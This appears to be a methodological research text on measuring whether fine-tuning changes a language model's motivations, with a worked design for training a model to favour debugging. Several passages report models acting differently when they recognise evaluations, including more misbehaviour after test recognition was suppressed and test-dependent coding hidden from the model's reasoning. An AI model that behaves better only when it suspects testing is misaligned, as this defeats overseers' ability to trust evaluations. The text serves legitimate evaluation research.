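Training can teach a model to talk about a preference without changing what it does, and it can change a model in ways that don't show up in a single test setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, a chosen share of which were subtly harmful. He then asked the model unrelated questions about whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed, and compared it with a version trained only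 on correct answers.

With 75% harmful answers, the share of replies that declined the extra resources fell by 1.2 percentage points when reasoning was on, well within the noise, and by 30.4 points when the same model's reasoning was off. The training strongly influenced what the model said only when reasoning was off. Neither figure is the true measure of motivation in the functional sense, so experimenters should run their measures with reasoning on and off.

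### When a model guesses what the experiment is for

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists minimising demand effects among the standard principles for experiments on people. One way to do this is blinding, or not telling participants what the experimenter is varying. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues that blinding can backfire with language models. For instance, if a prompt gives a high price for a drink without explaining why, the model may respond as if the shop were expensive or the drink unusually good. The answer then reflects those assumptions as well as the price.

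Training and steering have an advantage here because the experimenter can give the changed and unchanged models exactly the same text, so any hints in it are the same for both. A prompt intervention may itself hint at what the researchers expect. To check for this, the experimenter can tell the unchanged model in some sessions that the researchers expect it to choose debugging, and in others that they expect it to avoid debugging. If this alone shifts its choices by 25 percentage points, a 20-point effect from a motivational prompt could be entirely a demand effect.

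A model may also recognise that it is in a test without guessing the test's purpose. Cook and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when it could tell that someone might be judging its answers. The evidence on how much recognition matters is mixed:

- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, meaning that they complied at different rates depending on whether they appeared to be under observation.
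- Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite work in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.
- In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it treated the request as a test of its limits.
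- *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that recognising a test significantly affects safety behaviour, but differently in different models.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering against features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested and more likely to misbehave. The model may have behaved better before the steering because it recognised the tests. The steering might also have disrupted its judgement in general, which is again a reason to compare it with steering in random directions.

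Discarding the sessions in which a model says it is being tested doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes what models mention unprompted from what they can detect when asked. Donnelly and colleagues report UK AISI figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards but spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%. Suppressing the remarks doesn't remove the behaviour either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to write code differently under test. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, gaps of 7.0% and 65.3% remained between behaviour in and out of tests.

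Activations aren't yet a reliable alternative. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without discussing the evaluation in its reasoning. Ten probes and two other ways of reading activations failed to predict the symbol reliably. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in 5.0% of answers to a set of harmful requests, so this model mainly recognised questions that looked like an exam.

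The main danger in an intervention study is that the intervention changes how often the model recognises a test, or how it reacts when it does. If the trained and untrained models both recognise the test and react in the same way, the difference between them is unaffected. Kaplan had two AI judges rate how test-like each of his questions was, and found that training changed the answers to the most test-like questions at least as much as the answers to the others. A motivation study could run the same check and include at least one measure that looks like ordinary work.

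### Three tests of a real change

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* proposes three tests of whether an intervention has changed a state in the model or only one sign of it. Applied to motivation, they are:

1. Several independent measures move in the same direction.
2. The change predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it.
3. A trained model still differs from its base when both continue the same conversation.

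The third test keeps a model's own earlier words, such as "What a fun bug!", from influencing what it does next. However, a conversation written by one model differs slightly from what the other would write, and this may change behaviour, as it did in Ensign and colleagues' exit tests. Using some conversations written by each model would show whether this matters.

The three tests don't rule out a shared persona. The researchers trained one version of Gemma towards a joyful character. When it continued the original model's conversations, its frustration and desperation probe readings fell, its replies sounded less frustrated, and it misbehaved 29 percentage points less often. But it caught only 24.5% of the errors the researchers planted in solutions, compared with 40.5% for the original. All three measures fell together, but the model may have become cheerful partly by paying less attention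 to failure. The researchers warn that such interventions should not damage a model's ability to tell how well it is doing.

A debugging model could pass all three tests in a similar way. Suppose training teaches it to play an eager programmer. It might rate debugging highly, choose it, and keep working on hard bugs because that is what such a character does. This is still motivation in the functional sense, since the persona makes the model favour debugging. But the experimenter would be wrong to call it a preference for debugging in particular, and the motivation might vanish when a user gives the model another role.

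Failing the first test isn't conclusive either, because a rating may already be near its ceiling. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance which measures ought to change.

### A worked design: training a model to favour debugging

The experimenter writes 6,000 questions, each offering a debugging task and another task, and records which one the unmodified model picks. These questions and answers form the sham training set. For the other three sets, the experimenter replaces 25%, 50% or 100% of the answers with debugging. If the model originally picks debugging 20% of the time, debugging makes up 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the choices in the four sets.

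Sham training is a better comparison than no training, because fine-tuning can change a model whatever the examples contain. Kaplan's Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, but with only 35 requests, the difference could be noise. Training on each set twice, from different random starting points, shows how much the results vary between runs.

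The training examples contain no statements that the model enjoys debugging and no demonstrations of it fixing a bug. The training therefore acts directly on the model's choices, but not on its self-reports, effort or skill. The experimenter runs each measure in separate sessions and compares each trained model with the sham-trained one. The table shows the pattern of results to expect under each of four explanations.

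| Measure | Preference changed | Only talk changed | Compliance rose | Skill rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of debugging | Rises | Rises | Rises if the prompt hints at it | May rise with confidence |
| Choice of debugging, reworded and in both orders | Rises | No change | No change without a hint | May rise |
| Choice of debugging when told to avoid it | Higher than after sham training | No change | Lower than after sham training | No change |
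| Turns given up from a graded report to fix a bug | Rise | No change | Fall, as the report is the assigned task | Little change on easy bugs |
| Lists sorted to earn another bug | Rise | No change | Little change if free to stop | Little change |
| Success on easy assigned bugs | Little change | No change | Little change | Rises if there is room |
| Bugs started during free time | Rise | No change | No change | Little change |

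Some cells are guesses, and the experimenter can check them by training two more models, one only to say that it enjoys debugging and one only on good bug fixes. If the model trained on bug fixes also gives up more turns to fix bugs, the number of turns given up can't separate preference from skill.

Every measure that offers a task or asks about one also needs a version with other tasks. The effect specific to debugging is

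(debugging, trained − debugging, sham) − (other tasks, trained − other tasks, sham)

If the rating of debugging is 90 after training and 72 after sham training, while the average rating of other tasks is 79 and 65 respectively, the effect specific to debugging is 18 − 14 = 4 points, and the other 14 points reflect general enthusiasm.

The held-out measure is the free-time test, in which the model can do anything in a folder containing some faulty code. The test doesn't resemble the training questions, and the experimenter runs it only after the rest of the design is final. This guards against choosing a measure because it happened to show a large effect. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found a fall of about 18 percentage points on one of seven traits. He wrote new questions for that trait before the main study, which found a fall of 12 points.

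The experimenter also fixes the analysis before seeing any results, including how to count refusals and which measure is the main one. With seven independent measures and a 5% false-positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The number of turns given up is a good main outcome because it is never mentioned in training and it shows how much the model will give up for what it prefers. Seven measures are far fewer than the 38 instruments required under Hung's formula, but a strong intervention may produce larger differences than those between ordinary models.

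The experimenter can estimate how many scenarios the main test needs from Kaplan's rule that the smallest change a study will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. If the difference between the trained and sham-trained models has a standard deviation of 3 turns across scenarios, then 50 scenarios give a standard error of 3/√50 ≈ 0.42, and the test can detect a difference of about 1.2 turns. Detecting 0.6 turns would take 200 scenarios. Rewording the same 50 scenarios doesn't count as adding new ones, because a model's answers to different versions of a scenario tend to be similar.

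Before comparing models, the experimenter should run the sham-trained model twice and compare the two runs. The true difference is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero only about one time in 20. In Kaplan's study, the interval excluded zero in two of 40 comparisons on the main set of questions. All models should also run on the same server, since his readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

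A null result should be reported with a bound on the size of the effect. For example, if the estimated difference is 0.2 turns with a standard error of 0.42, the 90% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. The experimenter can then report that training probably changed the number of turns by less than one, which is more informative than reporting no significant effect.

Testing several doses helps to show whether the training content caused the change. An effect that grows as the dose rises from 25% to 100% is hard to attribute to a single odd training run. The growth can be uneven: with reasoning on, Kaplan's model showed no detectable change up to 75% harmful answers and then a fall of about 9 points at 90%.

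Suppose the fully trained model picks debugging in 85% of pairs, compared with 20% after sham training, but gives up no more turns to debug and fixes no more bugs in its free time. It has probably only learned how to answer questions that offer a choice of tasks. If the number of turns it gives up and its free-time bug fixing also rise with the training dose, and it gives up no extra turns to write a poem, a change in preference is the best explanation. To find out whether an eager-programmer persona is responsible, the experimenter can offer other programming tasks, such as writing a new feature, and repeat the tests with a system prompt that casts the model as a gardener. If the model prefers debugging in particular, results for the other programming tasks should stay near their levels after sham training. The more of the preference that remains under the gardener prompt, the less it depends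 on the persona.
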